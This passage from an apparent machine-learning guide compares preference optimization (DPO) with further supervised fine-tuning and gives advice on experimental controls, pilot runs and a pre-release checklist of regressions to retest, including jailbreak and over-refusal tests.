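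| Gets the content right, but users prefer other answers | Preference optimization |
| Has lost an ability it had before SFT | A shorter or gentler SFT run, then DPO |
| Has to choose between a right and a wrong label | More labels |

If preference optimization looks promising, the most useful control is more SFT on the chosen answers with the same compute. Both methods should get a few learning rates and at least two seeds. Small differences are easier to judge from the results for each prompt, as in the count of 25 problems against 8, than from two averages.

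A pilot run can also show whether the pairs contain enough contrast. If strong models wrote both answers, replacing the rejected answers with a weaker model's takes little work and may help more than a better judge. When reinforcement learning comes next, the models should be compared after that stage, so at least one short reinforcement learning run should start directly from the SFT checkpoint.

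Before releasing the DPO model, the developer should repeat the tests most likely to have got worse:

- jailbreaks, along with harmless requests that only sound dangerous
- every language that users write in
- instructions with strict constraints, which both Olmo 3 Think models followed less well after DPO
- summaries and other tasks where the model must not add information to a given text
- the variety of answers to the same prompt, if users will ask for several

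Answer length is also worth checking. If raters prefer the DPO model's answers only when they are longer, telling the supervised fine-tuned model to write more may produce the same gain without preference training.
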